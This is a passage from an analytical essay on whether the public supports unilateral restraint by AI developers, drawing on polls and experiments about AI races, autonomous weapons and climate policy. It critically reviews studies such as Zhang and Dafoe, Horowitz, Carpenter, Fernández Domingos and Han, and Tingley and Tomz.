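Each change has a margin of error of about ±0.16, based on a simple calculation from the published answers, or slightly more once the survey's weighting is included. Only the effect of the war-risk message on investing is larger than that.

GovAI describes this effect as a 27% decrease in agreement, but the share who agreed with investing fell by only about three percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by six, from 14% to 20%. The 27% is probably the fall in the average answer relative to the group that read no extra message.

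Even this effect may be due to chance. The common-humanity message contained the same warning and had almost no effect. Zhang and Dafoe also made six comparisons, and if no message had any effect, the chance of a result this strong in at least one of them would still be roughly one in ten. If the effect is real, it presumably comes from Musk's quotation, in which he blames competition between countries for the danger, whereas Hawking blames the technology.

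The nationalist message is more relevant to the question of restraint. People who read that China was on course to win were no more eager to keep up with it than people who hadn't read this. But everyone in the experiment had just read about Chinese spending, so it can show only the effect of further alarm on people who already have a race in mind, not the effect of mentioning a rival in the first place.

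The memo may also have contained nothing new for many people. In a separate random comparison in the same survey, 53% rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% rated American research that highly.

### Agreeing to race and to cooperate

Respondents could agree with both statements, and many did. Zhang and Dafoe found a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, so support for cooperating with China barely predicted support for investing. GovAI also reports that 29% of those who favoured cooperation also favoured investing. That looks low, because if about half the sample agrees with each statement and the answers are nearly unrelated, the overlap should be closer to 45%.

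Agreement bias may explain some of these answers. But as in the CBS News poll, people who want both cooperation and more investment may be conditional supporters of restraint. Someone who favours cooperation and opposes more investment could be an unconditional supporter, or might expect China to agree to a deal. To tell the two apart, Zhang and Dafoe would have had to ask what the United States should do if China refused.

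Respondents saw refusal as a realistic possibility. Their average estimates of the chance that the two countries could cooperate on various AI problems ranged from 40% for preventing intrusive surveillance to 48% for making AI systems act on human values.

People who read the war-risk message were more likely to treat the two statements as alternatives. The message may have helped them notice a conflict between joining a race and trying to avoid one. So some of the support for "both" in ordinary polls could come from people who haven't considered that arming might make an agreement harder to reach.

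### When others build the weapons first

Zhang and Dafoe asked about military AI in general. Other researchers have focused on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Many people object to these weapons on moral grounds, so they are a harder test of whether a rival's decision to arm can change people's minds.

Early polls found general opposition to fully autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about them in a YouGov survey. According to her report on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), 55% were opposed, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed. Campaigners for a ban valued such results because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience".

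Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. In survey experiments, he told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops. He also told some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz concludes that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to claim that the weapons violated the public conscience.

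Horowitz also varied what people were told about other countries. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of his lecture in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, reports that people were more likely to support autonomous weapons if told that other nations were developing them. Horowitz said the moral qualms suddenly went away when the developers were adversaries of the United States. The article gives no percentages.

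Sources agree less on how far support moved in the 2016 experiments. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study of the same weapons, describes opposition as weakening substantially when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter describes the respondents as only somewhat less averse, and points out in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that half were still opposed after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. That figure is hard to reconcile with a large shift, because 48% of the group that read no argument opposed the weapons, while 38% supported them and 15% were unsure.

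Carpenter mainly objects that Horowitz varied only the weapons' advantages. He didn't tell participants that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians, so he could learn what raises support but not what lowers it. Horowitz replies that the public was already opposed, so the informative test was whether anything could change that. He agrees that worse weapons would probably increase opposition.

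Horowitz's and Carpenter's findings are compatible. Participants in Horowitz's study who were given no argument leaned the same way as Carpenter's sample, but Horowitz showed that the early polls couldn't predict what people would want once a government described a threat. A test of public support for restraint needs this kind of pressure, because a country or company that holds back will constantly hear arguments against doing so. It also needs the opposite condition, in which rivals give up the weapon and support for restraint might rise.

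Two ordinary polls measured how support for developing AI weapons changes when other countries are developing them, though apparently neither assigned respondents to different questions at random. In 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, then whether it should be if adversaries were already doing so. In 2025 Gallup asked a similar pair of questions about American autonomous weapons, one of which supposed that other nations were developing them first.

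| | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| AI for warfare (Brookings, 2018) | 30% | 39% |
| The same, if adversaries are already developing it | 45% | 25% |
| US autonomous weapons (Gallup, 2025) | 39% | 48% |
| The same, if other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% |

Support rose by 15 points in one poll and 14 in the other, and overtook opposition in both. The polls were taken seven years apart, and AI changed greatly in that time, so the similar shifts suggest a fairly stable reaction.

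Opposition fell by about a third in each poll, so on these figures Horowitz's remark about qualms going away describes a minority of the people who had them. At most 32% of Gallup's respondents oppose the weapons unconditionally. If hardly anyone became more opposed on hearing that others were going first, the true share is close to 32%, and about 16% were conditional opponents.

The Axios headline *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) is more specific than the Gallup question, which was about other nations in general. Many respondents will have thought of China anyway, but some may have thought of Russia or no particular country.

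### Allies, enemies and other findings

*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), the closest successor to Horowitz's work, confirms the direction of the effect with a randomized comparison. In its survey of 2,500 people in the United States, respondents became more supportive of lethal autonomous weapons when they learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were.

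DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that concern for security can override opposition to these weapons. Their correlations support this, since people who perceived more competition from other countries and people who favoured American dominance were more supportive of the weapons. The result for allies fits the conclusion less well, because Americans have little to fear from a British weapon. People might infer from an ally's programme that the weapons work, or that enemies will soon have them. But they might also find the weapons more acceptable once respectable countries have adopted them.

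Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. So a rival's programme can make people want AI weapons without making them give up on an agreement, much as Zhang and Dafoe's respondents wanted both to invest and to cooperate. These people may still accept limits that rivals also accept, even though they no longer support unilateral ones.

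*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference to support for using autonomous weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target did change support, in similar ways in all four countries. The experiment varied who the enemy was but not whether it had autonomous weapons itself, so the result doesn't contradict experiments that found the opponent matters. It does suggest that a more threatening-sounding opponent isn't enough to raise support.

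The risk of error also had a strong effect in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In that experiment, 999 Americans read about a commander choosing between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a UN-mandated mission against insurgents. Most people disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion moved quickly in its favour when it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling people that officers would be responsible for civilian deaths had no clear effect.

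Much of the resistance to autonomous weapons therefore seems to depend on how well people think they work, and it can weaken even without a rival. Some of the effect of a rival's programme could also come from beliefs about how well the weapons work, because a weapon that several armies have chosen to build sounds more reliable than one that nobody has tried.

### Nine countries in 2026

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, the largest recent survey on military AI, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They did not randomly vary what people heard about a rival, and they state that their data can't support causal claims. The survey can still show whether people who feel threatened by other countries are more likely to support military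 AI.

Respondents judged how appropriate six uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom.

People who expected AI to benefit society were much more favourable to its military use. The estimated gap in support between otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the scale for expected benefits was about 2.7 points. People who were more willing to use military force in general were also more favourable, by about one point.

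Views of particular foreign powers mattered far less. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI more, but the least trusting scored only about 0.3 points higher than the most trusting. Trust in China was not clearly associated with support in any country, including the United States and Taiwan. Americans who trusted their own country to behave responsibly in the world were slightly more supportive, so American support seems more closely linked to confidence in the United States than to distrust of China.

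People who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that some people may apply the argument for matching rivals to armies: they see AI as dangerous, but expect other states to build it anyway and conclude that their own military must have it. The researchers also suggest that some people may just see AI as a powerful technology with large risks and large benefits. Their survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

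People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were more supportive of arming, which is evidence against the first explanation. If that explanation were right, people who saw the world as poorly governed should have been the keenest to arm, as Jungherr and colleagues expected.

### From armies to companies

Carpenter asked her respondents to explain their answers, and the vast majority of those who supported autonomous weapons wanted to protect their own forces rather than civilians. Soldiers can die if their country goes without better weapons that its enemy has. A developer that keeps a safety test after a rival drops it may lose customers, but its employees and users are no less safe. Someone who accepts autonomous weapons to protect soldiers could therefore still want a company to keep its safeguards.

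National loyalty should also matter less when the rival is another American company. Most Americans side with the United States against China, but few can have strong loyalties between Anthropic and OpenAI, since most respondents in the Slingshot Strategies survey couldn't tell the AI companies apart. Both considerations suggest that the shift of 14 or 15 points in the weapons polls overstates how much opinion would shift if people heard that a rival American developer had dropped its limits. If the rival were Chinese, the shift might be closer to that size.

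Opposition to autonomous weapons is partly moral, which may make it unusually likely to last when rivals build them. A person who believes that a machine should never decide to kill can keep that belief even if her country's restraint achieves nothing. Few people can feel that way about delaying a release or screening users' requests. People support such measures because they expect them to prevent harm, so the argument that one careful company makes no difference could persuade more of them.

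The experiment on allies suggests that people didn't become more favourable to the weapons only because they felt threatened, since an ally's programme also affected their views. Perhaps they partly judge what is acceptable by what others do. If so, a developer that kept a safety practice would lose support when several respected competitors dropped it, even if none of them threatened anyone. This is speculative, since it relies on one result that has other explanations.

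The experiments also concern whether a country should have a weapon at all, whereas a developer with stricter safeguards still builds and sells its model. The closest military equivalent would be a country that builds the weapon but keeps a human in control of it after its enemies have stopped doing so. Jungherr and colleagues found that people in all nine countries cared about human control over lethal force, but did not establish whether they would still insist on it in that situation. People might well be more willing to insist on human control than to forgo the weapon, because their country would give up some speed but still be armed.

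## What people do when they run the race themselves

Respondents in the weapons experiments judged what their country should do, with no money at stake. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave people a company to run and paid them by how well it did. If a player's company holds back and falls behind a rival company, the player loses real money.

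### The game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 of them completed the experiment. About 44% of the players were South African and 11% Polish. They received £2 for roughly 20 minutes, plus whatever they earned in the experiment. The computer paired each player with a stranger and told both that they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy". The instructions described a technological race but didn't mention AI.

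In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Players could see their rival's previous choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onward, it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last.

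Each round also paid a small amount, in units worth 2p each:

| Player's choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The unsafe choice paid more in any single round, whatever the rival did. But most of the money came from the prize of 100 units (£2) for the player with the most steps at the end. Players who tied got 50 units each.

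Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds ÷ all rounds)

A setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race, including the prize. Only winners and tied players could suffer one, so losers kept their round payments however many risks they had taken. The maximum risk of a setback was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum of 10%.

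### Why a player who is behind may choose Unsafe

Suppose the maximum risk is 60%. One player chooses Unsafe in the first round while the other chooses Safe, and both then choose Safe for three rounds. The leader has 4.5 steps and the follower has 4. If the race ends after the fifth round, their average earnings, allowing for the risk of a setback, depend on their last choices:

| Choices in round five | Follower earns | Leader earns |
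|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 4.6 | 93.6 |
| Follower Unsafe, leader Safe | 49.3 | 49.3 |
| Follower Safe, leader Unsafe | 4.2 | 81.9 |
| Both Unsafe | 5.6 | 81.6 |

A follower who stays Safe loses the race and ends up with less than 5 units. If he chooses Unsafe and the leader doesn't, he draws level and has 0.6 + 3 + 2.4 + 50 = 56 units, with a 12% chance of losing them all. If the leader also chooses Unsafe, the follower still loses the race, but he earns slightly more in the round and can't suffer a setback. So Unsafe is better for him in either case. The leader does best by matching the follower's choice. Raising the maximum risk to 90% changes the amounts but not either player's best choice.

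The payoffs also penalize a player who chooses Safe regardless of what the rival does. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, she earns about 103 units on average and her rival earns 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, they average only 27 units each. Both would therefore gain if they both chose Safe instead, but each would have a reason to switch back to Unsafe.

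Fernández Domingos and Han show that always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium of their game, because a player can always gain by switching to another strategy. When the maximum risk is 90%, the stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Against an Unsafe rival, a player who does this stays half a step behind but avoids the setback, which is better than winning at that level of risk.

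### Two predictions that failed

The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and three co-authors. Companies in the model choose repeatedly between slow, safe development and fast, risky development, and more successful strategies spread as companies copy them. Such models imply that the level of risk should matter a great deal. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the version that Fernández Domingos and Han adapted to their experiment. At the reconstruction's main setting, companies choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60%, and 2% when it is 90%.

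Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. But from the second round onward, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

They had also predicted that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. These picks did not significantly predict who would choose Unsafe. If anything, players who had picked the riskier gambles chose it slightly less often.

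Risk may still matter, even though the experiment found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. With about 240 players in the two groups, it could have missed a real difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups also played on different dates, and 43% of the 90% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its members were South African. Once they accounted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

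### What the rival did and who was ahead

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. In the simplest analysis that included that move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had just chosen it (margin of error 1.9 to 3). An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 70%.

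Fernández Domingos and Han's title mentions falling behind first, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step further behind, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's first-round choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Leaders were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe in the simpler analysis that combined all situations, though the difference could be due to chance.

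Falling behind is hard to study in this game because a player's position depends entirely on past choices. Both companies move at least one step per round, so the leader is always the player who has chosen Unsafe more often. Comparing leaders with followers therefore partly compares bold people with cautious ones, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Pham and colleagues found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but the rules guarantee a gap in that direction, so it doesn't show what motivated the players.

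Even the finding about rivals is weaker in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered. In that analysis, the effects of the rival's last move and of position both narrowly miss the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.057 and 0.064). However, it gives each pair of players its own baseline, which may absorb some of the influence the two had on each other, so it could underestimate the effect. The true strength of the tendency to follow a rival probably lies between the two sets of estimates.

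These exploratory results need replication because researchers who search a dataset can test many patterns in many ways. Some patterns will look convincing by chance, and researchers are more likely to report those. For example, one reasonable change to the analysis determines whether the result on position is significant. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, funded Han's part of the work and had some interest in evidence that competition makes companies reckless. The researchers reported that both main predictions failed, which is a reassuring sign that the funding didn't dictate the results.

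A replication would preregister the predictions about rivals and position. It could also pair people with a computer that chooses Safe or Unsafe at random, and give some players a random head start, to separate the effects of rivals and position from players' own boldness.

### Other races

Only one published experiment seems to have paid people to run an AI race. Pham and colleagues reanalysed its human data and found that the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight in their statistical model. This supports the emphasis on rivals, but the reanalysis isn't an independent replication, and Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote it.

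Pham and colleagues also sorted the players into four rough types. About half opened aggressively and then tended to match the rival's behavior, and 39% started cautiously. Only 5.6% were in a type defined by trying to catch up. The types overlap considerably, so the exact shares mean little, but the overall pattern is another reason to think the rival's conduct mattered more than position in the race.

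The main experiment used AI language models as players instead of people. Depending on the model, they chose Unsafe from 17% to 83% of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 56% for people, so the models are no substitute for human players here.

Economists have studied similar contests without AI. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired players at random in a laboratory race for a patent and varied their starting positions, so that bold players were not always ahead. But the players decided how much to invest in research, not whether to drop a safety practice.

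In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that academics have developed since 2019, players act as company executives and government leaders while AI advances. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers report that technology firms in the game generally end up racing, and often give safety low priority internally while stressing it to governments. This fits the tendency to follow rivals, in a richer setting than a choice between two options. But people playing a game about an AI race may expect to race, and the developers' observations don't show how the same players would have acted with more careful rivals.

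### Promises to be safe

Players in the 2026 experiment couldn't make promises to each other. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the race model to explore what would happen if they could. Before the race, each company may offer to develop safely, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a company commits and then develops unsafely, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. Companies that never commit are free to take risks.

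In the model, mutual promises backed by penalties produce more safe development than punishment alone when unsafe development benefits each company but leaves everyone worse off. Most of the companies willing to commit are conditional cooperators, which develop unsafely if the other company refuses to commit. The model therefore gives a reason to expect such promises to work, but not to expect a company to keep its limits alone.

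Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different model and reach a compatible result, that binding firms to a commitment improves welfare in some circumstances. Both results are theoretical, and the 2026 experiment is a reason to treat them with caution, because its players ignored a difference in risk that should have changed their behaviour almost completely. Fernández Domingos and Han list commitments, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns among the things they would like to test next.

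### Players and citizens

The experiment measured how people compete, so it can't show what they want from a developer. A player who chooses Unsafe after a rival does is trying to win £2 under rules that reward speed. As a citizen, the same person has no share in the prize and may use the product, so they can still admire a developer that keeps its safety limits when rivals don't.

The game also leaves out harm to the public, which is the main reason for a citizen to care. A setback in the game hurts only the company that took the risk, so a player who chooses Safe protects only her own winnings and gives her rival a better chance at the prize. In reality, an unsafe model could harm millions of people who had no say in building it. Citizens therefore have more reason than these players to want restraint, and players might choose Safe more often if their risks fell on a bystander.

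People who have run the race themselves may be more forgiving of a company that follows its rivals, because they have watched a competitor pull ahead and know how little a safe choice can earn. Their behaviour in the race might therefore predict how readily the public would excuse a developer that drops a safety practice, even if it doesn't predict what the public would prefer.

A researcher could test this by adding to each race a bystander who owns neither company and loses money whenever either has a setback. Before the race, the bystander would say what one company should do in response to each choice its rival might make, as in the Zurich experiment. Half the bystanders could play a race themselves first. If they then became more willing to let the company match an unsafe rival, that would suggest that people excuse matching more readily once they have felt the pressure to do it.

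## What research on unilateral climate policy found

Pollsters have asked far more often about unilateral restraint by countries than by companies. Since 2002 they have repeatedly asked Americans whether the United States should cut its greenhouse gas emissions even if other countries don't. A country that cuts emissions bears the cost itself, through more expensive energy and perhaps lost industry, but every country shares the benefit, so those that do nothing can free-ride on those that act. The rivals in this research are other countries, and the country that acts alone gives up money rather than a lead in a race.

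Public support for unilateral climate policy gained practical importance with the Paris Agreement of 2015. As McGrath and Bernauer (2017) explain in *How strong is public support for unilateral climate policy*, the agreement relies on policies that each country adopts voluntarily, whereas the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had tried to share out emission cuts centrally. Governments are very unlikely to adopt ambitious policies voluntarily without strong public support, so researchers began to measure that support.

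### Asking the same people about both cases

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) brought together surveys from 26 countries. In 2009 the German Marshall Fund had asked about 1,000 people each in the United States and twelve European countries whether their side should do as much as it could to fight climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% said their side should do as much as it could, ranging from 61% in Turkey to 92% in Portugal.

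That figure probably overstates unconditional support. The question gave no option to people who wanted no climate policy at all, and it asked about rivals that do less rather than nothing.

A World Bank poll in 16 countries, conducted before the Copenhagen climate summit, came closer to the design that AI polling lacks. It asked each person what their country should do in two cases. If the other countries reached an agreement, should it commit to limiting its emissions? And if they failed to, would it still have a responsibility to take steps against climate change? Tingley and Tomz combined the answers to sort people into four groups:

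| Country | Act whatever others do | Act only if others do | Act only if others don't | Never act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 countries | 86% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| China | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Japan | 77% | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| United States | 73% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
| Russia | 67% | 19% | 2% | 13% |

The second question was easier to say yes to than the first, because "taking steps" could mean very little and the word "responsibility" encourages people to agree. Tingley and Tomz point out that the Marshall Fund found nearly as much unconditional support with more even-handed wording. The second question's wording therefore probably didn't create the majority, though it may have enlarged it.

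Naming particular rivals made little difference. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues offered people the option of cutting US emissions only if both industrialised countries and developing countries such as China and India cut theirs. About 9% of those with an opinion chose it, while 80% wanted the United States to cut its emissions regardless of what others did.

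Unconditional support is far more common in these surveys than in the Zurich contribution game, where the students spent their own tokens.

### When other countries pollute more

Tingley and Tomz gave 708 American adults more options than yes or no, so that they could identify people who want a large cut in fossil fuel use if other countries join and a small one if they don't. The respondents read five scenarios, in which most other countries changed their use of fossil fuels by anything from a large increase to a large decrease. For each scenario, they said what the United States should do, on a similar five-step scale. Tingley and Tomz scored a large American increase as −100, no change as 0 and a large cut as 100.

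When other countries kept their consumption the same, the average score was 53. It rose to 64 when they made small cuts and to more than 70 when they made large ones. But when the others burned more, the average stayed about where it was. Individual answers show why:

| Change in other countries' consumption | Wanted more American restraint | Wanted less | Didn't change their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
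| From no change to a small cut | 22% | 3% | 75% |
| From a small cut to a large cut | 18% | 5% | 77% |
| From no change to a small increase | 9% | 7% | 83% |
| From a small increase to a large increase | 10% | 8% | 83% |

When other countries cut emissions, far more people wanted their country to follow than to relax its own efforts. When other countries polluted more, about as many people wanted to make up for the increase as wanted to match it, so the two groups cancelled out. One respondent wrote that the United States should make large cuts to offset a large increase elsewhere, and could ease off if others made large cuts.

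In all five scenarios, 55% of respondents gave the same answer. Another 23% consistently wanted the United States to do more as others did more, 5% wanted it to do less, and the rest had no steady pattern. Tingley and Tomz call the 55% unconditional, but that group includes the 11% of the sample who always wanted American consumption to stay the same, which isn't support for restraint. Only 43% of the sample always wanted the same cut, whether large or small.

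Support for some kind of cut was higher than that, because a person can adjust the size of a cut to what others do without abandoning it. An average score of 53 out of a maximum of 100 is possible only if more than half the sample wanted a cut. Since at least 8% wanted only a small one, the share who wanted a cut must have been at least about 57%, even when most other countries were burning more. The sample came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so the figure for all Americans would be lower. Among Republicans, 29% always wanted the same cut, compared with 53% of Democrats.

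People who don't want their own country to pollute more in response to another country's pollution may still want to punish that country. Tingley and Tomz asked respondents about a country that had said it would use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Only 3% thought the United States should burn more in response, but 48% wanted to criticise the country publicly and 37% wanted to cut off trade with it. When the country had promised its cuts in a treaty, support rose to 59% for public criticism and 51% for cutting off trade.

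Most polls on AI have missed the possibility that when a developer drops its safeguards, people will want its competitors to keep theirs and the government to fine it, or will stop using its products. The people who protested against OpenAI's Pentagon deal reacted in roughly this way.

### Two experiments in China and the United States

In 2015, Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, and Robert Gampfer published a survey of about 1,200 people each in the United States and India, testing whether voters care as much as policymakers about other countries acting too. They found that citizens supported climate action even when their country acted unilaterally, although politicians often assume that voters insist on reciprocity. Bernauer told Inside Science, in *Citizens Support Unilateral Climate Action*, that policymakers generally ask for a "level playing field" because they fear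 that acting alone will make their country's industry less competitive.

*Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019) examines public support for climate agreements when other countries visibly fail to cut back. In late 2016, after the Paris Agreement, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States and randomly assigned them to six groups. One group read nothing about coal, one read only about their own country's coal consumption, and the other four also read that consumption had risen or fallen elsewhere. In a conjoint experiment, everyone then chose five times between two international climate agreements with randomly varied features.

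The information about other countries hardly affected Chinese respondents but had some effect on Americans. When Americans read that British coal use had risen, their chance of choosing the most popular agreement fell by 12 percentage points but stayed above 75%. Those who read that China was burning more coal became more eager to include China in an agreement. Americans were also less put off by an agreement's cost when other countries were burning more coal rather than less, the opposite of what one would expect from reciprocity.

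Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer conclude that other countries' failure to act doesn't by itself reduce public support for climate policy, but their design supports a narrower conclusion. Respondents had to pick one of two agreements every time, so the average agreement had a 50% chance of being chosen whatever people had read about coal. The experiment could therefore detect a change in the kind of agreement people wanted, but not a loss of interest in having one. Every option was also an international agreement, so nobody chose whether their country should act alone. Many Chinese respondents wrongly thought their own country's coal use hadn't increased, but excluding people who misunderstood the information barely changed the results.

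*Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022), a later study by the same researchers, addresses domestic policy more directly. In experiments in China and the United States, people supported further action at home when they learned that other countries were cutting emissions. When other countries' emissions rose, people didn't necessarily want their own country to do the same. Whether they did depended on their country's past behaviour and on which country was polluting more. This is the asymmetry that Tingley and Tomz had found, with an exception for some rivals.

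### Evidence that participation matters

Other researchers have found that people care a good deal about which other countries take part. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reported a conjoint experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support was higher for agreements that included more countries, cost less, shared the costs fairly and imposed a small sanction on countries that missed their targets. In the United States, changes that made an agreement look fairer and more effective could raise support from 29% to 47%. *Commitment-Failures* found that people in China also preferred wide participation, and Americans particularly wanted China to be included.

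These comparisons are between larger and smaller agreements. Someone who prefers an agreement of 150 countries to one of 20 may still prefer the smaller agreement to no agreement at all.

*Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, 2022) tested whether support for a carbon tax is higher when other countries adopt it too. In April 2019, the researchers asked 2,000 adults each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about the tax, an extra charge on fuels based on how much carbon dioxide they produce. One random group read that their own country had decided to introduce the tax, and 53% approved. The other group read that their country "and other major economies" had decided to do so, and 59% approved.

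People who read about the joint tax were more likely to expect it to help their children and grandchildren, and to think it would share the costs of climate action fairly. To test how much expected effectiveness mattered, Bechtel and colleagues told some respondents what most experts thought the tax would achieve. When respondents were told it would avoid only a few of the damaging consequences of climate change, participation by other countries made almost no difference to approval. When they were told it would avoid most of them, participation raised approval from about 57% to 62%. The second result implies that effectiveness isn't the whole explanation, since people who already expected the tax to work still liked it better when other countries joined.

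A second experiment, also with about 2,080 Americans, varied what climate policy would cost households at home and in other major economies. Respondents were 25 percentage points less likely to choose a very costly policy at home than a cheap one when households in other countries paid very little, and 21 points less likely when those households paid a lot. They also preferred the two costs to match exactly. High costs abroad therefore made a costly policy at home somewhat more acceptable, but the cost at home had a much larger effect.

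### A bonus or a condition

The two sets of findings can both be true, because a policy can gain support when other countries join and still keep most of its supporters when a country acts alone. A participation bonus is the extra support that restraint gains when others take part. Participation is a condition for people who would withdraw their support without it.

In the carbon tax experiment, support was six points higher when the question mentioned action by other countries. Without that mention, the tax kept about nine-tenths of its support. Because the experiment compared random groups, the totals don't show how many individuals would support the tax only if other countries acted. But the climate surveys suggest that only about 3% to 5% of people want action only when others refuse. If that also holds for the carbon tax, about 48% to 50% of respondents supported it unconditionally and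 9% to 11% supported it only if other countries acted.

This estimate probably overstates unconditional support, because the first group read nothing about other countries. Some of them may have assumed that the rest of Europe would introduce the tax too. If they had read that other major economies had refused, approval might have been below 53%.

Other studies in these four countries also suggest that people consider what other nations do but don't base their views on that alone. *What Determines Climate Policy Preferences* found that expected benefits, costs, and other nations' contributions helped explain support for climate action. Someone who cares a lot about other nations' contributions might still support a unilateral policy that was cheap or clearly useful.

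People may also fail to react to news that other countries are polluting because they already expected it. Someone who assumes that most countries will do little learns nothing new from reading that they are burning more coal, but is surprised to read that they are cutting back. Supporters of an AI developer that keeps safety limits may likewise assume that its rivals are racing. If so, telling them this would reduce their support only slightly, while a rival's decision to adopt the limits too could increase support considerably. None of the climate studies tested this explanation by recording what people expected beforehand.

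Public support for a climate policy can come to depend on other countries' actions as the policy's cost rises. LSE's *Does international action affect domestic opinion on climate change policy* quotes Liam Beiser-McGrath on later research into carbon taxes in two countries. He and his colleagues found that spending the revenue on climate measures could help win majority support for a tax of up to $50 to $70 per tonne. The public would accept a higher tax only if other industrialised countries introduced one at the same time. Beiser-McGrath contrasts this with his earlier finding that other countries' actions had little influence.

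Tingley and Tomz found no sign that higher costs make people's support for climate action depend more on what other countries do. In the World Bank poll, people who thought energy prices would have to rise were at least as likely to support unconditional action as people who didn't. That is weak evidence about costs, because people who accept that prices must rise may have cared more about the climate to begin with. Tingley and Tomz also reanalysed an experiment that randomly set the cost of an agreement between $6 and $2,400 per household a year. The cost didn't affect how much Americans preferred an agreement that also bound developing countries. This is better evidence, but it is of little use for judging support for acting alone, because both options were agreements. Bechtel and colleagues, who varied costs both at home and abroad, found a statistically significant effect of other countries'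 efforts only when the cost at home was high or very high. On balance, support for restraint seems to depend more on what others do when restraint is expensive.

### What people think others would do

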